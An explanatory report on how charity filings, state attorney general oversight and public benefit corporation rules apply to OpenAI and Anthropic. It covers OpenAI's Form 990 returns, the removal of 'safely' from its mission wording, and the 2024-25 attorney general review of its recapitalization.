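# Charity filings, attorney general oversight and public benefit corporation reports as transparency over AI developers

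## How charities and public benefit corporations report, and to whom

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are two of the largest artificial intelligence developers in the United States. A charity controls OpenAI's business. That business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that the directors must balance against profit. Anthropic also has a trust that elects some of its directors. Each of these legal forms has its own reporting duties and its own overseers, who may be the federal tax authority, state attorneys general, stockholders or trustees. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with hospitals, universities and socially minded businesses in mind, but the rules also require AI developers to account for their purpose as well as their finances.

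### Charities and the attorney general

A nonprofit corporation has no owners to receive a surplus, so any money it takes in beyond its expenses goes back into its purpose. If that purpose is charitable, the corporation is a charity, and courts interpret "charitable" broadly. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* lists the relief of poverty, the advancement of education or religion, the promotion of health, governmental purposes, and anything else "beneficial to the community". The purpose must benefit a significant part of the community rather than particular private people. Few charities have a broader purpose than OpenAI's, which since 2015 has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable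 work.

A state creates a nonprofit corporation, but the federal government decides whether to exempt it from tax, usually under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires a 501(c)(3) organization to operate exclusively for exempt purposes and bars its earnings from going to any private shareholder or individual. Under the IRS's *Organizational test*, it must also dedicate its assets permanently to those purposes, so that they stay charitable if it dissolves. It is exempt from most income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. It may not campaign for political candidates and may lobby only within limits. If an insider takes an excessive benefit from the charity, the IRS can tax the insider and any managers who agreed to the deal. The charity must also file a yearly return, Form 990, which is public.

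Stockholders can sue directors who waste a company's money, but a charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too indefinite to have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Somebody who relies on a food bank, for example, cannot ordinarily sue its board over a bad investment. American states therefore let the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sue on behalf of everyone the charity should serve, an approach they inherited from English law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings, who is elected by a state of about a million residents, therefore represents everybody on Earth for this one purpose.

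OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because it incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware but has its headquarters and much of its property in California. The California attorney general has the main responsibility for supervising charities in that state and can investigate and sue those that misuse charitable assets, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Releases Updated Guide for Charities* (2024). The office's public registry held more than 109,000 charitable organizations in September 2024, so the office can look closely at only a few of them.

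### Public benefit corporations

A PBC, by contrast, is a business that can pay dividends to its stockholders and owes tax like any other company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as "a for-profit corporation" whose board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. No attorney general represents the people whom that benefit should help, and the directors owe those people no duty on account of it.

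A takeover bid shows how the PBC form changes directors' choices. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Because the offer was so high, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price. They could still have sold, because the form allows directors to favor the public benefit but does not require them to.

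OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as a corporation that must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. This description gives the mission a little more weight than the statute does, since the statute requires directors to balance the mission with stockholders' financial interests.

The term "public benefit corporation" has different meanings in California and Delaware. In California it is the everyday name for a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", the most common kind of charity in the state. Such a charity's assets belong irrevocably to its charitable purposes. The California Attorney General's Office tells would-be founders that the board may dissolve the charity but cannot take the assets back. California's nearest equivalent to a Delaware PBC is called a "benefit corporation", a for-profit company accountable to its shareholders. OpenAI's business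 and Anthropic both operate from San Francisco under Delaware charters, so "PBC" in their names refers to the for-profit kind.

Other large developers have neither form. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a traditional for-profit corporation (Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), and so is Meta. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, states its mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", which is close to the wording of Anthropic's charter, but a mission statement on a website is not legally binding. Neither was "Don't Be Evil", the motto Google put in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. Google and Meta must give investors the usual financial reports, but no law requires them to report on whether their AI has benefited humanity.

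Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, doubts that a company's legal form changes much. In her view, all the leading companies end up moving "to the beat of the market" because training and running AI systems takes so much capital. She may well be right about how they behave, but a charity's books are open to inspection in a way that an ordinary company's are not, and an attorney general can take a charity to court over its purpose.

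### How OpenAI and Anthropic fit these forms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it completed what it calls its recapitalization, which turned the for-profit arm into a PBC with ordinary shares. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the two have the same mission and that the Foundation remains in control.

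The OpenAI Foundation's financial stake in OpenAI Group is separate from its control of the company. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its control comes from Class N stock, a special class of shares that only the Foundation holds and that lets it appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group.

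That separation matters more as the company sells new shares. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new funding at a valuation of $852 billion, but gave no new figure for the Foundation's share. If all of that money bought new shares at that valuation and the Foundation bought none, its stake would fall from 26% to about 22%, but its right to appoint directors would not change.

It is unclear whether the Foundation uses that right independently, because largely the same people run both bodies. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, up to halting a release. OpenAI committed to moving a second Foundation director off the company's board within a year.

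No charity stands above Anthropic. It has been a for-profit company throughout, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how voting power divides. The trust holds the Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove directors who together make up a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. (Anthropic has a Class N stock too. It belongs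 mostly to business partners and has almost no votes, so it is close to the opposite of OpenAI's.)

The trust's majority depends on a seat that the trustees can't fill alone. They fill three of the seven seats outright, but Ortutay reports that filling the seventh, potentially the tie-breaker, also requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

### Who reads the reports, and who can act on them

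Charities report to the public through Form 990. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) reports on its purpose mainly through a benefit statement, which it must give its stockholders at least once every two years. A PBC's charter or bylaws may require it to publish the statement, but the Delaware Code does not. California is stricter with its own benefit corporations, which must prepare a report every year and either post it online or supply it on request.

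The state is the third audience, and it often receives information that nobody else does. A charity incorporated in California must give the attorney general 20 days' notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets, according to webinar slides from the California Attorney General's Office. In Delaware, Jennings made advance notice of significant governance changes a condition of not opposing OpenAI's recapitalization. A state can also issue an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over documents or answers before any lawsuit begins. The state and the courts largely decide whether the public learns what was handed over.

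Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its initial public offering, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anyone who can afford a share can now become a stockholder and receive what stockholders receive. Federal securities law also requires Anthropic, like any listed company, to publish regular financial reports. Gadinis expects the listing to bring out "a lot more information", partly because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. According to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement in June but had not decided when to list. It submitted the draft confidentially, so the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, could read it but the public could not.

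Two tests make such different arrangements comparable. The first is what a report discloses, to whom, and how long after the events. The OpenAI Foundation's latest Form 990 shows why the delay matters. It valued the Foundation's interest in the business at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, more than the net assets of any other American charity. The New York Times obtained the filing and published its main figures on 1 December 2026, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By then the figure was eleven months old, and OpenAI had raised money at a much higher valuation.

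The other test concerns enforcement: who can act, on what legal ground, and with what remedy? In outline, the possibilities are these.

| Who can act | On what ground | With what remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A state attorney general | Charity law, on behalf of the beneficiaries | Subpoenas, a lawsuit, court orders to protect assets or remove directors, negotiated conditions |
| The IRS | The terms of the tax exemption | Taxes on insiders, or loss of the exemption |
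| A PBC's stockholders, if they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth where that is less | The directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit | A lawsuit against the directors |
| The OpenAI Foundation's board | Its Class N stock and its Safety and Security Committee | New directors, or a halt to a release |
| Anthropic's trustees | Their Class T stock | New directors, for the seats they control |

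The table does not include members of the public, who can read a Form 990, complain to a regulator or tell a reporter, but generally cannot make a charity or a PBC change course or make an attorney general sue. The attorney general decides whether to sue, and has other cases, limited staff and, in most states, elections to win. The remedies also don't always suit the problem. Revoking the OpenAI Foundation's tax exemption, for instance, would cost the charity money without making any AI model safer.

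## OpenAI's Form 990 filings

OpenAI's nonprofit filed nine returns for 2016 to 2024. In the first three, it was a research laboratory with paid staff. From 2019, it seemed to do less and less itself while the company beneath it grew quickly. The tenth return was the first to put a value on the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, at $167 billion.

### What the IRS asks, and when

An organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form instead of the full Form 990, according to *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofits. OpenAI's revenue was below $200,000 in 2021 and 2022, but it had to file the full form because it still had nearly $20 million in assets.

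A charity uses Form 990 to describe its mission and its three largest programs, list what its directors, officers and best-paid staff earned, and answer questions about governance, such as whether it has changed its governing documents. Separate schedules cover its grants, dealings with insiders, related organizations and claim to be a public charity. (A public charity passes a test of public support or falls in a listed class, so it is not subject to the stricter rules for private foundations.) An officer signs the form under penalties of perjury. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed its forms for 2023 and 2024.

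A charity whose year ends in December must file by 15 May, but it can get an automatic six-month extension to 15 November. OpenAI has used nearly all of that time. Altman signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024. He signed the 2024 return on Monday 17 November 2025, the day it was due, since the 15th fell on a Saturday. By then, the events of January 2024 were about 22 months old.

Section 6104 of the Internal Revenue Code lets anyone inspect a charity's returns for three years, along with its original application for exemption. A public charity may black out its donors' names. The penalties for breaking the filing and inspection rules are small. A charity that files late or leaves out required information owes $20 a day, up to $10,000 or 5% of its gross receipts, whichever is less. If its receipts exceed $1 million, it owes $100 a day, up to $50,000. Inflation adjustments have raised these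 amounts slightly. Refusing an inspection also costs $20 a day. A charity automatically loses its exemption only after failing to file for three years in a row. A $50,000 penalty is negligible for a charity with $167 billion, so the perjury declaration and the risk of embarrassment probably do more to keep its returns complete.

The IRS doesn't require charities to have their accounts audited, but California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires it of any charity that must register with the state and takes in $2 million or more in a year, excluding most government money. The charity must also let the public see the audited accounts. OpenAI filed its registration form with the attorney general's registry in August 2017 (OpenAI, 2017). The table applies the $2 million threshold to the nonprofit's own revenue, using ProPublica's figures.

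| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year-end ($ million) | Above the audit threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 2.2 | Yes |
| 2019 | 31.9 | 3.3 | 30.8 | Yes |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 21.3 | Yes |
| 2021 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 19.9 | No |
| 2022 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 18.6 | No |
| 2023 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 21.1 | Yes |
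| 2024 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 14.0 | No |

OpenAI's answers about audits changed between its 2023 and 2024 filings. For 2023, it told the IRS that independent auditors had audited the nonprofit as part of consolidated accounts, which combine a parent with its subsidiaries. For 2024, it said that an outside accountant had compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's statements but that no one had audited them. Investors valued the business at $157 billion that year, but the nonprofit that controlled it had too little revenue of its own for California's audit rule to apply.

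### From laboratory to parent company

OpenAI applied for its tax exemption in 2016. Its assets at the time included a $10 million loan from Altman, one of its four founding directors, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

The nonprofit then did the research itself, and its early returns gave outsiders unusually precise figures for what an AI laboratory paid its staff. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist, earned $808,243. Altman and Elon Musk, both directors, took no pay. In 2018 the figures included $384,167 for Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. ProPublica's summaries of the 2016 and 2017 returns also flag business transactions with insiders, but its summaries of later returns do not.

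Computing costs are harder to see in the filings. Salaries made up about 59% of the nonprofit's spending in 2016 and 26% in 2018. All other spending, including computing, rent and staff benefits, rose from $4.6 million to $38.4 million over those two years. Computing is the most likely cause of the increase, since total salaries fell between 2017 and 2018 while the laboratory trained larger models.

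The yearly totals also need careful reading. OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018 explains that a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The audited accounts counted the money as 2017 revenue, but the tax return counted it as 2018 revenue, where it made up 40% of the total.

OpenAI moved its payroll to a new for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit's expenses dropped from $51.5 million to $3.3 million, although donors gave it $33.6 million that year. The nonprofit paid Sutskever $29,167 in 2019, while related organizations paid him $234,274. By 2020 the nonprofit paid him nothing. The 2019 return lists "other salaries and wages" as minus $1,264,221, presumably because the new company took over staff costs that the nonprofit had already booked.

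OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the charity that controlled the company reported revenue of $44,485 for that year. The figure was no doubt correct, because a Form 990 covers only the organization that files it, not the finances of separately taxed companies it controls. The filer lists those companies in a schedule of related organizations. In its 2024 return, OpenAI listed thirteen, described each one's activity as "Research and Technology", and gave no figures for their income or assets.

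### The returns for 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows gross receipts of $5,363,248, nearly all from gifts. The nonprofit spent $2.9 million, including $2.6 million in grants. New York University received $395,000 for work on ethics and journalism, and Duke University received $333,333 for research on AI and morality. The return also lists three transactions with OpenAI Global LLC, one of the for-profit companies. In the largest, which OpenAI valued at $2,426,005, the nonprofit leased facilities, equipment or other assets to that company.

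That return covers November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and he came back within days. It lists who held each office and when, and shows that Emmett Shear earned $3,720 for ten days as chief executive. Altman signed the return a year after these events. It doesn't explain why the board dismissed him, because the IRS doesn't ask for that information.

OpenAI's gross receipts fell to $691,271 in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Investment income made up $686,838 of this and gifts the other $4,433. The grants OpenAI gave nearly tripled to $7.6 million, including about $4.9 million for fourteen research grants on "superalignment", its word for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, received $950,000 each. Another $1 million went to Meridian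 Prime for an AI safety fund.

The 2024 return was the first that OpenAI prepared under the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation. In the previous year's return, OpenAI called the nonprofit "the governing body for all of OpenAI". In the 2024 return, it became the governing body for "all of OpenAI Foundation", which literally means that it governs itself. The new wording seems to be the result of a search-and-replace of the old name.

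The pay tables give outsiders some evidence about the directors' independence. In 2024, the nonprofit itself paid one officer $12,933. A related organization paid Altman $65,638 and paid each of the eight directors whom OpenAI counted as independent between $53,494 and $143,702. The charity's directors were therefore paid by the business they were supposed to oversee. IRS rules allow this, because a director can receive reasonable pay for board work and still count as independent.

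The return gives much less information about shares in future profits than about salaries, though the shares matter far more at a company like OpenAI. The IRS tells charities to list anyone who took part in an equity-based pay arrangement and to give the amounts. OpenAI answered that three people in its pay table held "profits interests" issued by a related organization, with a liquidation value of $0 at grant. It did not name the three people or give a later value.

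OpenAI also answered "no" to every question about business transactions with insiders. Those questions cover the nonprofit's own deals, and they include deals with a company only if insiders control more than 35% of it. Smaller stakes that executives hold in OpenAI's business partners therefore do not appear on the form, and some became public only through Musk's lawsuit.

### What losing "safely" changed

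The 2024 return became news because OpenAI had changed its mission statement. In the previous two returns, OpenAI had described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, it wrote only that its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and wrote about it for The Conversation.

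The word "safely" appeared in only two filings before the 2024 edit, not in all of them as Fortune (2026) reported. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted the wording from each return and found that OpenAI added the word in 2022. All the earlier versions mentioned safety in some other way. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", and from 2021 it meant to develop and deploy such technology itself. The 2024 edit was therefore larger than the headlines suggested, since it removed every reference to safety from the mission statement, along with the phrase about financial return, which had been there since 2016. OpenAI's removal of a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" in the 2018 return attracted much less attention.

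Willison argues that the mission statement on a Form 990 has real legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. The statement is certainly evidence, and an officer signs the return under penalties of perjury. But a Delaware charity's certificate of incorporation sets its purpose, and the charity can amend the certificate only through a formal vote and a filing with the state, so changing the wording on a Form 990 does not change that purpose.

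The certificate doesn't seem to have contained the word either. In April 2025, seven months before Altman signed the 2024 return, Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quoted the purpose in the company's articles as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2025) used the same wording in a letter to California's attorney general the next month. The 2024 return also suggests this. When the IRS form asked whether OpenAI had made significant changes to its governing documents since its last return, OpenAI answered yes but described only its new name. So the edit brought the tax return closer to the certificate without changing the legal purpose.

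Ebrahim reads the edit as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety, and he faults the attorneys general for allowing it. The certificate weakens that reading, because it used the short wording well before the return did. He argues more convincingly that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company to safety if neither mission mentions it. A state lawyer would have to argue that unsafe artificial general intelligence can't benefit all of humanity. That case seems fairly easy to make in principle, but a court would still have to decide how much risk the mission allows. OpenAI's agreement with California has its own clause fixing the mission, which gives the state something firmer to enforce than a line on a tax return.

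### Documents on request

OpenAI's stated policy on public access to its documents has become more restrictive. Its 2018 return asked whether the public could see its governing documents (such as its certificate of incorporation), conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements, and OpenAI wrote, "Documents available upon request." In both its 2023 and 2024 returns, it wrote, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

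WIRED's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) reported that the magazine learned of the new policy from OpenAI when it requested the records in December 2023. OpenAI sent a financial statement that left out most of its operations. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reported that a spokesperson, Niko Felix, dated the change to 2022 and compared it with other companies' practice.

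OpenAI was probably within its rights to withhold its current bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy. Section 6104 covers a charity's returns and application for exemption but not those documents, and the IRS merely asks charities whether they share them. Federal law doesn't stop a charity from promising openness in one return and withdrawing the promise in a later one. California's audit rule, however, gives the public a right to financial statements for the years in which it applies. In December 2023, a month after the fight over Altman's job, the conflict-of-interest policy was the most important of these documents because outsiders wanted to know how the board handled his personal investments.

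### The first return after the recapitalization

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. Less than three weeks later, Altman signed a return stating that the for-profit subsidiaries "have a capped profit structure", with limits on what investors and employees could earn. Because the return covered 2024, this correctly answered the IRS's question, but it was out of date by the time he signed. The return included the name change, but the rest of the restructuring did not appear until the 2025 return. The New York Times published the contents of that return on 1 December 2026, thirteen months after the recapitalization closed.

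The delay did less harm than it might have, because OpenAI and the two attorneys general had announced the main terms on the day of the deal. The return added a year-end balance sheet. According to the Slashdot extract from the Times report, the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

Some of the Foundation's apparent $167 billion gain in a year is old wealth that earlier returns had left out, though nobody can tell from the returns how much. Before the recapitalization, the Foundation had a small investment interest in the for-profit companies and a right to all their profits above the caps. OpenAI gave no value for either on its 2024 balance sheet, so the total left out the charity's most important asset. The return showed $14 million in net assets, almost all of it cash. The recapitalization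 replaced those rights with ordinary shares, which OpenAI could value.

The new figure is also uncertain. About 16% of it, $26.8 billion, appears to be the Foundation's warrant, whose value depends on an enormous further rise in OpenAI's share price. The rest, $140.2 billion, depends on the valuation of a private company. If the Foundation still owned about 26% of the shares at the end of 2025, that amount implies OpenAI was worth roughly $540 billion. At the valuation investors agreed to in March 2026, eight months before the $140.2 billion figure became public, the same shares would have been worth about $190 billion.

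As a private company, OpenAI Group has no duty to publish accounts. Its 2025 results became public in June 2026 through a leak, about five months before the extended deadline for the Foundation's return. A company's accounts cover its sales, costs and debts, whereas the Foundation's return covers the charity's own shares, cash and grants. The return is therefore no help in judging whether the business can pay its computing bills, even though the Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of shares in that business.

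### Public charity or private foundation

The nonprofit gave about $41 million, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets, to more than 200 organizations in 2025. Most of this information was already public when the return came out, because Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) had reported the awards to 208 recipients on 3 December.

A private foundation, which is a tax-exempt charity that doesn't qualify as a public charity, must normally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. On $167 billion that would be about $8.4 billion, some 200 times what the nonprofit gave. The comparison is a little unfair because the nonprofit had held the stake in its new form for only two months, but two months of a 5% payout would still have been about $1.4 billion. In 2024, by contrast, the nonprofit gave away more than a third of the $21.1 million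 it had at the start of the year.

Giving has since risen a great deal. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend $1 billion during the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report. A billion dollars is 0.6% of the 2025 total.

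None of this breaks the payout rule, which doesn't apply to the nonprofit. After it took the name "OpenAI Foundation", some commentators guessed that it had become a private foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. The word "foundation" in a charity's name doesn't affect its tax status, which depends on whether it still meets one of the legal tests for a public charity.

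The 2024 return shows that OpenAI relied on a test requiring at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public. Support means mostly gifts and investment income. From 2020 to 2024 OpenAI received $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in investment income, so it reported a public share of 86.75%. Anything one donor gives beyond 2% of total support, here about $177,000, doesn't count as public unless the donor is a government body or another publicly supported charity. OpenAI entered zero for such excess gifts. If that is right, the $5 million it received in 2023 came from donors exempt from the limit or from donors who each gave fairly small amounts. Outsiders can't check, because a public charity doesn't have to disclose its donors' names.

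This test measures income, so a charity that owns $167 billion in shares can pass it with a few million dollars in gifts. The test counts dividends but not gains from selling the shares. On the 2024 figures, another $14 million or so of investment income would have pushed OpenAI below one third. A fallback test accepts 10% if other facts show that the charity is public in character. If OpenAI Group ever pays large dividends, the Foundation may need that fallback, new donors, or another legal route to public charity status.

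Besides the payout requirement, reclassification would subject the Foundation to a 1.39% tax on its net investment income, require it to disclose its large donors, and strictly limit its deals with insiders, even fair ones. Most seriously, a private foundation and its insiders together can normally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group at the recapitalization, as well as the Class N stock that appoints every director, so it would have to sell down its stake or find an exception. If the IRS reclassified the Foundation to make it give away more money, the charity could therefore lose control of OpenAI.

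OpenAI could argue that the Foundation's stake is exempt from both the payout requirement and the 20% limit, because the tax code excludes certain holdings that directly serve a foundation's charitable purpose and OpenAI says its business pursues the same mission as the charity. But an investment qualifies only if producing income is not a significant purpose, which would be hard to maintain about a stake that OpenAI presents as the source of future grants. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI has defended the arrangement by saying that the Foundation can give more as the company grows by keeping its equity and control. Nonprofit advocates told the Chronicle that they worry about the precedent for other corporate charities.

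In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and a third co-author doubted that the IRS or the state attorneys general could easily protect the charity's interests, given the regulators' depleted budgets and the profits at stake.

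## The attorneys general's review of OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined OpenAI's plans for about a year before they let the recapitalization go ahead. OpenAI gave them documents and negotiated with them in private, while everyone else relied on leaks, open letters and the company's own announcements.

### What the states could do

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives the state power to supervise charities and makes the attorney general responsible for seeing that they keep to their founding documents. The act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The California Department of Justice (2025), which the attorney general heads, cited those provisions in the memorandum of understanding (MOU) it signed with OpenAI at the end of the review.

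OpenAI never conceded how far that power reached. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about the scope of his authority or whether Delaware law should apply instead, citing the "productive cooperation" between the two sides. So no court ruled during the review on how far California's authority extends over a Delaware charity of this kind.

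Delaware's position was simpler because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The state's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Courts usually defer to a business decision made by directors with no personal stake in it. Not for Private Gain, the open letter to both attorneys general, argued that a charity's directors get less deference, and that even a deal approved by disinterested directors doesn't bind the charity if it clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets.

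Both attorneys general ended their reviews by promising not to object to the restructuring, although news reports often said that OpenAI needed their approval. California has a special statute for nonprofits that sell or transfer health facilities, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it didn't apply to an AI company. The states' leverage came from their ability to sue, and OpenAI's fundraising made that threat more serious. The company had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). A lawsuit that delayed the deal for a few months could have done great damage, even if the state eventually lost.

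A California bill, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion, but its sponsor's office decided that the subject needed more time, and lawmakers rewrote the bill to deal with aircraft liens. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suspected lobbying but offered no direct evidence.

### The first months

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a for-profit PBC. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in response on 9 October, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. It is less clear when California's investigation began. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta referred to an investigation lasting "the last year and a half", which would put its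 start in the spring of 2024, months before the plan became public, though he may have been rounding up.

On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy of Bonta's, wrote to OpenAI to ask about its restructuring plan, how it would transfer assets out of the charity, and what those assets were worth. He reminded the company that its articles of incorporation dedicated its assets irrevocably to its charitable purpose, and he asked for answers by 8 January. The public could read the state's questions, and the California news outlet CalMatters reported on the letter later that month. When its reporters asked whether OpenAI had replied, a spokesperson for Bonta refused to say, to protect the investigation, and the public didn't learn the answers.

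OpenAI published an outline of its plan on 27 December. The new PBC would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would receive shares in return for its existing interest, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI said its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The structure did prevent this, because OpenAI had designed it in 2019 to put the mission ahead of investors.

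### Control or money

Two groups of critics asked the states for different things. The first wanted the charity's wealth moved to people independent of OpenAI. On 9 April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups sent Bonta a 29-page petition. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked him to sue, to stop the restructuring while he established the full value of the charity's assets, and to have those assets transferred to one or more separate nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would require the state to respond. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, told KQED that the group did not oppose for-profit conversions in general.

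The petitioners cited the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. OpenAI's lawyers answered that OpenAI wasn't converting the nonprofit and that the 1990s cases were based on the health care statute.

The second group wanted the charity to keep control. More than 30 people signed the Not for Private Gain letter that month, including nine former OpenAI employees and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control, because its purpose was to make sure artificial general intelligence goes well, and no grant program could buy the influence it already had over a leading developer. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to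 pay for other good works.

OpenAI's main defense was that companies without a charitable mission would overtake it if it couldn't raise money on ordinary terms. The signatories replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. In their view, the best reason to believe that was OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity ahead of investors, which the plan would remove. Their argument seems right about the December 2024 plan. It is less convincing against a plan that keeps part of the duty, because the states then have to weigh a weaker duty at a leading company against a stronger duty at one that may fall behind.

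The signatories also warned that the attorneys general would lose their own power. The states could enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the public, but once a PBC controlled the technology, only its stockholders could sue over how it balanced profit and mission. The letter included 13 questions for the states to ask OpenAI. These included who would have recourse if the PBC acted against humanity's interests, and why the safeguards that Sam Altman had praised to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024.

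### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings later attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI's lawyers partly credited talks with both offices and with civic leaders. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for this purpose. The states pressed for nonprofit control, but nobody outside the talks can say how much they influenced the decision.

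OpenAI answered the petition on 15 May with a 13-page letter from lawyers at two firms. The letter became public because one of the petitioners' leaders, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, gave it to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

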